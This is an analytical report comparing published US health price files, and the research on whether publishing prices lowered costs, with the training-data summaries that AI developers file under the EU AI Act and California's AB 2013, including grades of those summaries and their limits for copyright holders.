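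Many argue that hardly anyone would use the price files without vendors, and the evidence largely supports them. KFF's *Challenges with Effective Price Transparency Analyses* (2025), which documents misleading and unlikely prices in the insurers' data, relied on data collected by the vendor Turquoise. So did *Within-Hospital Price Gaps Across National Insurers*, a study of five large insurers. The Congressional Research Service used another vendor, Payerset, for its Dallas table. But specialists can work without vendors. For *Within-Provider Variation in Prices for Commonly Utilized Services in Office Setting*, researchers downloaded the largest national insurers' files themselves and extracted 5.6 million rates.

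The reply justifies having vendors but not secrecy, and some vendors manage without much of it. Turquoise publishes its pipeline stage by stage, and Trilliant offers the raw hospital files alongside the cleaned ones. Academics routinely state their rules in a sentence or two. *Within-Provider Variation* dropped the lowest and highest 1% of prices for each service, whereas *Growth of Private Equity and Hospital Consolidation in Primary Care* kept prices between 75% and 1,000% of Medicare's. A reader who prefers one rule can rerun the analysis with it if the data are available. For payment benchmarks, Klapper and colleagues propose giving an independent auditor confidential access to the underlying rates to check that the published figure can be reproduced. This compromise would also suit vendors.

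### Do AI readers make volume harmless?

The size and messiness of the price files may no longer matter if software can read anything. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, made a version of this argument in May 2026. He said that price transparency is "not helpful" by itself but "game changing" with the right tools, and that people can already ask their phones for the cheapest place to treat a child's earache (HFMA's *Healthcare price transparency is heading for a more consequential phase*).

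Several companies now offer such tools. Trilliant's free chatbot, Oria, can identify which hospital gets the highest rate from a given insurer for a joint replacement, although it covered only Massachusetts at launch and Trilliant called it experimental (Fierce Healthcare's *Trilliant Health rolls out free AI chatbot*). Turquoise joined ChatGPT for Healthcare in November 2026. It also lets paying customers query its prices through Claude or ChatGPT (Turquoise Health's *Drug pricing data*). All these assistants search data that somebody has already cleaned, so they make the intermediary's work easier to use but don't show that an AI model could do without it.

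Published error rates are scarce. Park, Sannabhadti and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University report one in *Realizing the promise of healthcare price transparency for patients* (2025). They combined the files of 14 hospitals into a database and linked three language models. The first found the billing codes that matched a question, the second wrote the database query and the third explained the result in plain English. The system was 62% accurate on 39 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. When asked which hospitals were cheapest for a colonoscopy, it used prices for a colonoscopy with removal of a growth and based its conclusion on list and cash prices.

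Park and colleagues used small models, and current ones are much stronger, so 62% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. A good model should easily recognize that "PLN_NME" means "plan_name", write a program to unpack the files, and match provider numbers to the federal register. It should also spot implausible entries, such as a dentist's rate for a knee replacement. The size of the files is still an obstacle, but a modest one for a business. At 100 megabits a second, the Pennsylvania files would take about a day and a half to download. No patient would do that to compare two maternity wards, even with an AI assistant, so patients still need someone to keep a clean copy that their assistant can query.

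The Carnegie Mellon team blamed missing values and vague descriptions for much of its difficulty, and a stronger model can't recover missing prices. Such gaps appear common in Georgia, where analysts compared insurers' January 2026 files with 23 million claims from 2024 and 2025. They could match only 7.27% of the claims to a published rate for the same insurer, procedure and provider. For most of the rest, the insurer had published rates for the procedure but not for the provider who performed it. Some of the claims went unmatched because the analysts couldn't download two insurers' files and a third insurer's lacked some providers.

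For one surgeon's knee replacement fees, 57% of the claims the analysts could match fell within the published range, 29% were above it and 14% were below it.

| Insurer | Published rate or range | Median fee in the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna | $389 to $3,889 | $2,594 |
| Centene | $11,317 | $1,656 |
| Cigna | $2,113 | $3,260 |

An AI model that read these files perfectly would report that Cigna pays this surgeon less than a fifth of what Centene pays. According to the claims, Cigna pays about twice as much as Centene. Aetna's range is accurate, but so wide that a reader learns very little from it. Newer contracts and the billing codes that raise a surgeon's fee for complicated work, which the files leave out, may explain some of the differences. They seem unlikely to explain a published fee nearly seven times the usual payment.

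Software can still flag suspicious prices, such as Centene's $11,317, which is far above the other insurers' rates, and find every hospital where the two sides' files disagree. But somebody has to see the contract or the payments, as Georgia's analysts could, to learn which price is right. Skenes told HFMA that states such as Colorado, which have begun to review insurers' files more actively, could soon use AI to check them in bulk. Regulators are well placed to do this because they can order an insurer to explain a suspicious price.

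## Did publishing health prices change what anyone paid?

Publishing correct prices saves money only if someone acts on them. Patients could go to a cheaper hospital, employers and insurers could bargain using the prices their competitors pay, and hospitals could cut prices that look bad in public. Some states and employers built price websites years before the federal rules, so researchers know more about how patients respond than about how employers, insurers and hospitals do. Studies have generally found small savings, which seem to come more from bargaining than from patients shopping around. In some markets, publishing prices raised them.

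### Patients with a price tool

In 2011 and 2012, two large American employers gave their staff an online tool that showed what they would pay out of pocket at different hospitals and clinics. Desai, Hatfield and colleagues (2016) compared 148,655 of these employees with 295,983 similar employees of other companies, in the year before the tool was introduced and the year after. Average outpatient spending rose by $212 among employees offered the tool, from $2,021 to $2,233, and by $153 among the others. Spending therefore rose $59 more among those offered the tool, and adjusting for differences in health and demographics left that figure unchanged. Only 10% of the employees offered the tool used it in its first year.

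The tool probably didn't make people spend more, since the two employers may have differed from the others in ways the matching didn't account for. But any saving would have been small because few employees used the tool. If every user had cut their spending by a tenth, average spending across all employees would have fallen by only about $20.

Studies of other tools disagree. *The impact of hospital price and quality transparency tools on healthcare spending*, a 2022 systematic review, lists one study of 105,637 patients in which the cost of imaging tests fell and another of 843,533 Californians that found no effect. Carvajal, Ody and Whaley (2024), in *The Relationship Between Pricing Transparency and Price Competition*, cite research in which patients used price information to choose cheaper laboratories but not cheaper doctors. A blood test is much the same at any laboratory, so patients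 lose little by choosing on price.

New Hampshire gives its residents much clearer information than the federal files do. Since March 2007, its HealthCost website has let patients enter a procedure, insurer, remaining deductible and postal code. It lists providers by what the patient would pay, cheapest first. The state calculates these prices from insurance claims, which record real payments, so they don't include ghost rates.

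In *Equilibrium Effects of Health Care Price Information*, the economist Zach Brown compared 70 kinds of scan listed on the website with 219 that were not, using 2.1 million visits between 2005 and 2011. Over the five years after the launch, the total cost of a visit for the listed scans fell by 3% relative to the others, or about $29 on an average visit of $950. Patients' own payments fell by 5% on average, and by 11% in the fifth year. Patients who had not yet used up their deductible saved about 10%, while those who had used it up, and so had little reason to look for lower prices, had no measurable savings.

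Brown estimates that 8% of the patients who could have used the website for a scan did so. If those patients alone had produced the 3% saving, each would have had to cut the cost of a visit by nearly 40%. That is possible for some scans, since switching from an average provider to one in the cheapest quarter would have saved a patient 44% on an MRI. But it seems too much to expect of every user, which suggests that something besides shopping also lowered prices.

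In a later experiment, researchers ran a large online advertising campaign for HealthCost. Visits to the website rose by more than 600%, but insurance claims showed no resulting shift towards cheaper providers.

The federal hospital rule has changed some patients' choices. *The hospital price transparency rule is working* (Yaraghi and Pan, 2025) compared Florida hospitals that complied with the rule with those that did not, before and after the rule. Patients who were paying for planned care themselves became more likely to choose a hospital that had published its prices. Those hospitals simplified their pricing for these patients and gave them less intensive care, with shorter stays. There was no similar pattern among insured or emergency patients, and hospitals did not change how they charged or treated insured patients.

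The article doesn't give the size of these changes. Hospitals also decided for themselves when to comply, so those already competing for cash patients may have published earlier, which would exaggerate the effect of publishing. A shorter stay could mean either less waste or worse care. The group that responded is small, since about 92% of Americans had health insurance in 2022.

### Bargaining with a competitor's price

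Insurers could also use New Hampshire's price website, HealthCost. In 2010, Anthem, the state's largest insurer, publicly argued that Exeter Hospital charged too much and cited HealthCost as evidence. Anthem eventually negotiated lower rates with the hospital.

Brown looked for the same effect across the state by tracking each scan's price at a given provider for a given insurer. Patients switching to cheaper providers can't affect that comparison, so any fall must come from the provider's side. More than two years after the launch, prices were about 2% lower. Insurers and providers renegotiate at most once a year, which would explain the delay. But lower negotiated prices should also have reduced the cost of visits by patients who had used up their deductible, and Brown found no reduction.

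Mathematica's *Moving Markets* reaches much the same conclusion about HealthCost. It found that the state's efforts had not directly changed patients' behaviour, but had pressured expensive hospitals to lower their demands and sped up a move to insurance plans that reward patients for choosing cheaper providers.

As buyers, hospitals also bargain better when they know what others pay. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices*, Grennan and Swanson (2019) studied hospitals that gained access to data on what similar hospitals paid for supplies. The hospitals then negotiated lower prices, mainly for brands they bought in large volumes and had been overpaying for. Long-term contracts limited the savings on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

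A published price can help either side of a negotiation. Suppose a hospital charges Insurer A $30,000 for an operation and Insurer B $20,000. Once these prices are published, Insurer A can demand to pay $20,000 too. But another hospital in the same city, which Insurer A pays only $20,000, can ask for $30,000. *Price transparency in the Dutch market-based health care system* (Franken, Douven and colleagues, 2025) argues that publication should therefore bring prices closer together, while the average moves in favour of whichever side has more bargaining power.

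Dutch insurers have had to publish negotiated prices of up to €885 since 2016. A study of 205 common hospital services found that the typical gap between one hospital's price and the average shrank from 19% of the average to 14% by 2022. The average price rose by 7.4% over those six years, no more than general inflation. The study had no comparison group, and the government barely enforced the rule, so publication may not have caused the gap to shrink.

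### Evidence from the federal price files

American prices also seem to have converged. Turquoise Health's *Is Price Transparency Helping?* tracks negotiated rates for 37 services at 234 hospitals in large cities from December 2021 to June 2024. It found that hospitals in the cheapest quarter raised their rates by 3.4% a year, while those in the most expensive quarter cut theirs by 6.3% a year. At that pace, over two and a half years, a $10,000 price would rise to about $10,900 and a $30,000 price would fall to about $25,500, narrowing the gap from $20,000 to about $14,600.

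Errors in the files could produce the same pattern. If a hospital entered $90,000 instead of $9,000 in 2021 and corrected it a year later, it would start among the most expensive hospitals and then appear to cut its price by 90%. A price entered too low by mistake would seem to rise when corrected. The early files had many such errors. Turquoise Health also sells price data, so it has an interest in showing that the data matter.

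*Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care*, by Xiao, Boe and colleagues, tests whether prices fell more where hospitals disclosed more, using 89 billing codes for cancer care at 228 hospitals. When disclosure of a treatment's price was 10 percentage points higher, the yearly change in that price, after inflation, was 0.82 points lower, for example a fall of 1.82% instead of 1%. TechTarget reports that reductions were larger for routine services such as radiation therapy.

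This is better evidence than convergence alone, but it is still an association. Hospitals in competitive cities may disclose more and cut prices more without the disclosure causing the cuts. The study also covers the same months as Turquoise Health's study and a similar set of large cities, so the two probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Comparisons between hospitals conflict. According to van Baal and Strang, hospitals with high or medium compliance with the federal rule have lower prices than those with low compliance. Hao and colleagues found the opposite for six of the ten cancer operations they studied. Neither result shows that publishing prices changed them, because cheap and expensive hospitals may differ in how readily they comply.

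Employers have the strongest reason to use the prices but face two obstacles. Whaley (2024), a health economist, told a Senate committee that many employers can't get their own plan's claims data, so they can't monitor the prices that others negotiate for them. Even employers that can compare prices often find few cheaper hospitals of good quality nearby, because hospitals have merged. Insurers negotiate for many employers and have the data, but GAO notes that they have less reason to push for lower prices because they can often pass higher ones on through premiums.

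### Public exposure

Hospitals may also cut prices to avoid embarrassment, even if they haven't lost a patient or a negotiation. Some evidence supports this, but only for list prices. Chicago Booth's *In Health Care, Transparency May Affect Prices, but Not Patients’ Bills* describes a study by Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and Mark Maffett of more than two million procedures, some of them in states that had started requiring hospitals to publish their charges. List prices fell in those states, but the amounts that patients and insurers paid did not change significantly.

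A hospital can easily cut its list price without losing revenue when its contracts set payment as a discount from that price. If it lists a scan at $3,000 and gives an insurer 60% off, it receives $1,200. It can cut the list price to $2,400, negotiate the discount down to 50%, and still receive $1,200. The researchers suggest that this lets hospitals and politicians appear to respond to public anger about costs while bills stay the same. Federal rules now make this harder by requiring hospitals to publish negotiated rates as well, but nobody has yet separated the effect of publishing those rates from the effect of bargaining.

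### Can publishing prices raise them?

Competitors also read published prices. In 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The paper attributes little of the rise to a building boom or a shortage of capacity.

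Only a few firms sold concrete in each region, and they competed by giving secret discounts. Suppose every firm lists a load at 1,000 kroner, and one quietly offers a builder 850 to win a job. The firm gains a customer while the discount is secret, but once the authority publishes it, rivals can match it and the firm's other customers will ask for it, so the firm earns less on every load and gains no business. Firms that understand this stop discounting without meeting or agreeing on anything, which economists call tacit collusion.

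Hospital markets resemble the concrete market in that a city may have only a few hospitals. But hospitals can't respond to a rival's discount until their next contract, and insurers are large buyers that can use the published prices to negotiate lower rates.

The best test in health care is a randomised trial in New York. FAIR Health, a nonprofit that runs a large database of insurance claims, had a public website that gave typical prices for each area. Barnes, Glied and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Price Transparency in Outpatient Provider Markets*, worked with FAIR Health to add the list prices of individual doctors and other providers. They treated each of 57 procedures in each of 31 areas of the state as a separate market, which made 1,767 small markets. The website showed individual prices in 948 of these, chosen at random, and only the typical price in the other 819. The organisers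 advertised the website in taxis and on billboards in Times Square. The claims data covered more than 205,000 providers over two years.

List prices rose 0.75% more where the website showed them. The increase came mostly from providers who had been cheaper than their neighbours, and patients did not move to cheaper providers. The simplest explanation is that doctors found out they were charging less than others and raised their prices, knowing they would lose few patients. The effect was about 2.5% for procedures that patients seldom have outside their insurer's network, and close to zero for those they often have out of network. Few patients pay the list price for in-network care, so the rise probably cost patients little directly, though list prices can affect later negotiations.

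No American study described here found a price rise close to Denmark's. But the New York trial deserves more weight than the studies that found falling prices because, unlike them, it randomised what people could see. It tested only list prices, so it can't show what happens when providers and insurers both see negotiated rates.

### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the effects of proposed laws for Congress. Its *Policy Approaches to Reduce What Commercial Insurers Pay* (2022) considers three ways to lower the prices that private insurers pay hospitals and doctors. Price caps could cut those prices by more than 3%, and in some versions by more than 5%. Promoting competition would cut them by 1% to 3%. Greater price transparency would cut them by 0.1% to 1% over the first ten years, a reduction CBO calls "very small."

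CBO's main reason is market power. Transparency makes buyers more sensitive to price, but it doesn't increase the number of sellers. If a county has only one maternity ward, for example, no insurer can sell a plan there without it, even after learning that wards elsewhere charge half as much.

CBO estimated the additional effect of stricter rules and a new national claims database with a public website, compared with keeping the existing rules. The estimate is therefore not quite a forecast for the federal rules, though people sometimes cite it as one. CBO based the figure on a study of New Hampshire's website and claims database, then adjusted it because many services would not be affected. Even 1% would be worth billions of dollars a year.

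Brown's findings complicate the argument about market power. In New Hampshire, prices fell more where a few providers dominated, perhaps because those providers had the highest margins to give up. In the New York trial, however, prices rose slightly more in concentrated markets. Scans may be a special case, because a patient can often get one at an independent imaging centre even where a single hospital dominates other care.

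### Whose costs moved?

The results differ mostly according to who could see a relevant price and whether they could take their business elsewhere.

| Who saw the prices | What they saw | Another option? | What happened to costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of two large firms (Desai and colleagues) | Their own share of the bill | Yes, but insurance paid about three-quarters | No saving |
| New Hampshire patients below their deductible (Brown) | Their own share of the bill | Yes, for scans | Their payments fell by about 10% |
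| Florida patients paying for planned care (Yaraghi and Pan) | Hospitals' posted prices | Yes | Charges fell |
| New Hampshire insurers (Brown) | Prices paid by every insurer | Often | Negotiated prices fell by about 2% |
| Hospitals buying supplies (Grennan and Swanson) | Prices paid by similar hospitals | Often | Prices fell where hospitals had been overpaying |
| New York doctors (Barnes and colleagues) | Competitors' list prices | Patients didn't switch | List prices rose by 0.75% |
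| Danish concrete firms (Albaek and colleagues) | Competitors' real prices | Buyers had few other suppliers | Prices rose by 15% to 20% |

Poor or irrelevant data may explain some of the null results. Insured patients in Florida didn't respond to the hospital files, but those files were hard to read and gave the insurer's price, not the patient's share. The New York website and the state laws that Christensen, Floyd and Maffett studied covered list prices, which few insured patients pay. None of these studies can show how insured patients would respond to a clear figure for their own bill.

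Other patients had that figure and still rarely changed provider. The employees in Desai and colleagues' study could see their own costs, and New Hampshire's advertising campaign sent many more people to a website that ranked providers by price. Cleaner federal files are unlikely to change this, because insurance pays most of the bill, patients tend to go where their doctor sends them, and some take a low price as a sign of poor care. Carvajal and colleagues report that patients respond more when an insurer pays only up to a set "reference" price for a procedure and the patient pays the rest. This gives patients a financial reason to look up the price, which publication alone does not.

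Brown (2019), in *An Empirical Model of Price Transparency and Markups in Health Care*, simulated a market in which every patient knew the price of every scan, and found that prices would fall by 22%. The low use of real price websites suggests that publishing prices achieves little of that reduction.

There hasn't yet been a fair test of how the federal files affect bargaining. Turquoise Health and Xiao and colleagues both used data ending in June 2024, before CMS made its standard template compulsory for hospitals on 1 July.

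## What do the training data summaries tell a reader?

The health price files ran to terabytes, but the EU's template for a training data summary is a six-page Word document. Most of the summaries published so far identify the kinds of data that went into a model but give very little detail about which books, websites or recordings were used. Intermediaries can extract the data from a badly built price file, but they can do little about details, such as a list of websites, that a developer never published.

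### The template, field by field

The table below follows the European Commission's *General FAQ* and the list of fields in *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

| Part of the template | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name and contact details; the model and its versions; any other model it started from; the date the model reached the EU market; the kinds of data (text, images, audio, video, other) and a size band for each |
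| 2.1 Public datasets | The large public datasets it used |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data or got it from other companies, with a description |
| 2.3 Scraped data | The names of its crawlers, when they ran, what they collected, and the top 10% of domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on data from people using its products, which products, and what kinds of data |
| 2.5 and 2.6 Synthetic and other data | Whether AI models generated any of the data, and which models; any other source |
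| 3. Data processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size bands for text are very wide: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion (Maynard, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). A token is a word or a piece of one. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 133,000 tokens, so the top band starts at about 75 million novels. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face, are both in that band, so the size field no longer separates the largest developers from the rest.

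The template doesn't require developers to report proportions either. A developer that trained almost entirely on licensed data ticks the same box as one that licensed a single dataset. The think tank Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets, and objected in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* when the Commission chose ranges instead. The Commission had received more than 430 responses to its consultation and later comments from 111 interested parties, including developers and copyright holders, and describes the template as a balance between them.

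One summary may cover several models only if each model's summary would be identical. A developer that adapts an existing model describes only the data it added and refers readers to the original model's summary, but sometimes that summary doesn't exist. Hugging Face built SmolLM3 from an earlier model and gave no details of the earlier model's data, probably because older models have until August 2027 to comply.

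### Grading the first five

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tries to find and grade every summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports its first results. The researchers searched the web, developers' legal pages and the places where developers post their models. By 20 January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, they had found four summaries. They also graded a Microsoft document that looked like a summary but lacked the official title.

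They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. Some developers had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future criticised one such passage, from Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since filed a summary for that model.

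Each summary gets two scores, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency score measures whether the developer has provided the required information clearly, completely, consistently and correctly. The usefulness score measures whether people with a stake in the data can find the document, understand it and act on it. Each of the 242 questions is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiplied by a weight of up to 25 for importance. In a section with two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the first would score 96%.

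| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. It answered the template's question about data from the web by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

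The grades have limits. Questions that don't apply aren't scored, so Bria, which says it trained only on licensed data, got an A for a short document. The scoring treats the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a developer could lose marks without breaking the law. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. Outsiders can't see the data, so "correctness" means only that the researchers found no contradictions, and a developer that invented its sources consistently would still score well.

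### From 39 summaries to 80

On 7 August 2026, days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab had graded 38 of them and thought another 20 models should have had one. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the lab accused most developers of box-ticking.

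The researchers had some of the same complaints as people who have searched for hospital prices. The summaries were very hard to find, and the researchers came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its documents about the models. Google published one document for a family of models, even though it had trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often revealed important differences.

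The more serious complaints were about missing content. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. The template asks which websites a developer scraped, but none of the developers named any. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers. In the section on illegal content, xAI's summary for its model Grok described no measures to remove child sexual abuse material. Other answers were too vague to rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content.

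Some of these gaps may come from honest confusion. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the rule on the top 10% of domains was unclear. This uncertainty doesn't explain why developers left the field empty, or why they omitted the Common Crawl version, which they presumably know.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The number of summaries has doubled since August, but developers have also released many new models, and summaries' share of the two lists combined fell from 66% to 63%. These shares are rough, because one summary can cover several models, and several of the 80 are for old Microsoft models that don't need one until August 2027. In August, the researchers complained that they could find only one summary from a Chinese developer.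 DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs, but the list of models without summaries includes none from Alibaba or Moonshot, so the true number is probably higher than 46.

The researchers have now graded 64 summaries. Eleven got a B+ or better for usefulness, nearly all from small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+, and both of Google's got a C. The developers with the most money and lawyers produced worse summaries than a Polish volunteer project, so cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. Small open developers do have an easier job, since many use only public datasets and have fewer secrets to protect.

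### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, calls the Office's approach before August very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests to the press two days later. The Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a training data summary and others that had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine. Virkkunen did not name the companies,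 whereas CMS publicly names every hospital it acts against.

The AI Office was apparently still investigating in early December. It seems to have pursued missing documents first, as CMS did with hospitals. This will probably produce more summaries, but a developer with a vague summary faces less risk of enforcement than one with none. Because no one audits the underlying data, a developer's employees are among the few people who could recognise a false summary, so the AI Office's new whistleblower tool may matter more than its complaint form.

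### One author and one book

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She first has to find the summary for that model. If the model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, she won't find one, because OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol. OpenAI may have thought one document was enough for both, but she has no way of knowing whether the Luna summary applies to Sol.

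Suppose she does find a summary, and it is typical. From the first part, she learns that the developer used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, of which her novel would be at most one part in 75 million. If the list of public datasets includes a collection of books, she may be able to check whether hers is in it. If it includes only Common Crawl, without the version, she can't look up which pages the developer used. Even the version might not help, since Common Crawl collects web pages and would contain her book only if somebody had posted the text online.

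She will learn from the section on private datasets that the developer licensed some text. This adds little, because her publisher would already know if it had licensed her book.

Pirated copies are most likely to turn up in the scraped data, but the developer hasn't listed any websites. Suppose it had complied fully by listing the top 500,000 of the 5 million domains it scraped. A large pirate library might be on that list, but a small site that had posted a few of her chapters probably wouldn't be. Even if the library were listed, she would know only that the developer had taken something from a site that held her book, not whether it had taken the book.

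The crawler's name and dates would be more useful in practice. EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. If the developer has filled in the field, an author can use the crawler's name to block it from her website, which helps protect her next book, and use the dates to check whether it visited before or after she opted out.

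She could also ask the model to recite a chapter, but neither success nor failure would settle whether it was trained on that chapter. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise text without ever reproducing it. Other researchers have shown that a model can complete, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data.

The novelist needs to know whether a particular text is in the training data. Shen and colleagues call the ability to check this membership access, and no current law requires it.

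### Proof before a lawsuit

The summaries don't tell copyright holders whether a developer used their work. Those who sue must first prove that it did, as Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, and those who would rather sell a licence need to know before they can negotiate.

Outsiders can see a chatbot's answers but not its training data, which has been a problem for Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher with a claim against Google. The case is the first about generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave his view on 3 November 2026. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing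 supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar did accept that the Gemini chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer people's questions.

The opinion doesn't bind the court, and a better summary might not have saved the claim, because Szpunar also objected that training a model is not an online use of a press publication. But a list of scraped websites that included the publisher's would have been some evidence.

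In the United States, a court let authors who were suing OpenAI inspect its training data. They learned more from the lawsuit than they would have from a summary, but few authors can afford to sue.

### Goals and the access they need

Shen and colleagues argue that the disclosures required by data transparency laws can't serve the goals legislators announce, that nobody is in a good position to check them, and that even accurate disclosures may not change how developers behave.

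For the first point, the researchers matched each goal to the least information that would serve it. The table gives a selection.

| The reader's goal | The least they would need | Do the EU or Californian summaries provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include any personal information | A general description of the data | Yes, California's does |
| Find out whether the data include a particular person's details | A yes or no answer about that text | No |
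| Find out whether the data include a particular book | A yes or no answer about that text | No |
| Judge whether the data represent the population fairly | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Check that the model didn't see the test questions in advance | A yes or no answer about each question | No |
| Avoid products that rely on badly paid data workers | Details of who labelled the data and what they earned | No |

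Some goals need something other than data transparency. For example, a reader who cares about bias would do better to test the model. Representative training data, which people worried about bias often ask for, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model, because a developer can give extra weight to under-represented groups during training.

For a yes-or-no service, someone would have to decide whether a paraphrase, a translation or a long quotation in a review counts as the book. A developer that searched only for exact matches could answer "no" even if the data contained one of these. Only a person with access to the data could confirm the answer. Researchers are working on checks that rely less on trusting the developer, such as planting unique phrases in a text and later looking for traces of them in a model. A novelist might be able to do this with a new book, but not with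 books that are already online.

### The nutrition label

Shen and colleagues think the food nutrition label, which campaigners for data transparency often cite as a model, is a poor one because officials have rarely checked whether American labels are accurate.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973, after the spread of processed food led shoppers to ask what was in it. The FDA splits responsibility for labels with the Department of Agriculture, which reviews them and defines claims differently, while the Federal Trade Commission covers deceptive advertising. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped doing random checks. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

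Federal law lets competitors, but not shoppers, sue over a false label. In 2014 the Supreme Court let POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sue Coca-Cola over a juice that POM said contained hardly any pomegranate.

A false training data summary would be harder to catch than a false food label. The FDA could buy a carton and measure the vitamins, but nobody can identify a model's sources by testing the finished model. Competitors are also unlikely to expose one another when most of them scrape the same web.

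### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 sets no standard format for disclosures and names no agency to enforce it. When legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, a committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Industry groups objected that the terms were vague and that the bill threatened trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", let developers give the number of data points as a range, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

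The main developers have complied in very different ways. OpenAI posted a short statement that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic tried to cover every item in the law and gave some details of how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's summary the most detailed but thought none of the three was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

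When US law began to require companies to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked a penalty for leaving it off but hardly any for listing it unnecessarily. Google's sentence is similar, since a developer that admits its data "may" include copyrighted work protects itself without telling the novelist anything about her book.

xAI went to federal court to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. It also argued that the law never explains what consumers would do with the information, so that only competitors would benefit. That is a self-interested argument, but it is close to what Shen and colleagues say about disclosures that don't serve their goals.

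### Why developers stay vague

California's attorney general could probably enforce AB 2013 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect the penalties. An author would have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose that it had used her book, not because it used the book.

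Detailed disclosure can cost a developer far more. Under US copyright law, courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed, so a developer that listed 1,000 pirated novels would give the novelists evidence for claims of up to $150 million. If it wrote "publicly available data" instead, it would risk a few thousand dollars. The sums would change if courts decided that training is fair use, but many of those cases are still open, and until they are settled a careful lawyer will advise vagueness. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in the European summaries it read in August. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary gave no information about the sites the company had scraped.

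The EU's maximum fines are large enough to change companies' incentives if the AI Office treats a vague summary as a breach. If it penalises only missing summaries, a short, uninformative one will remain the cheapest way to comply.

Even a candid summary might not change much. If every model that writes well has learned from copyrighted books, a customer who objects can't switch to one that hasn't. Shen and colleagues therefore want laws to serve intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can press developers on everyone's behalf. The AI Accountability Lab already does this for the European summaries, though when a field is empty it can only report that.

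### The case for a modest summary

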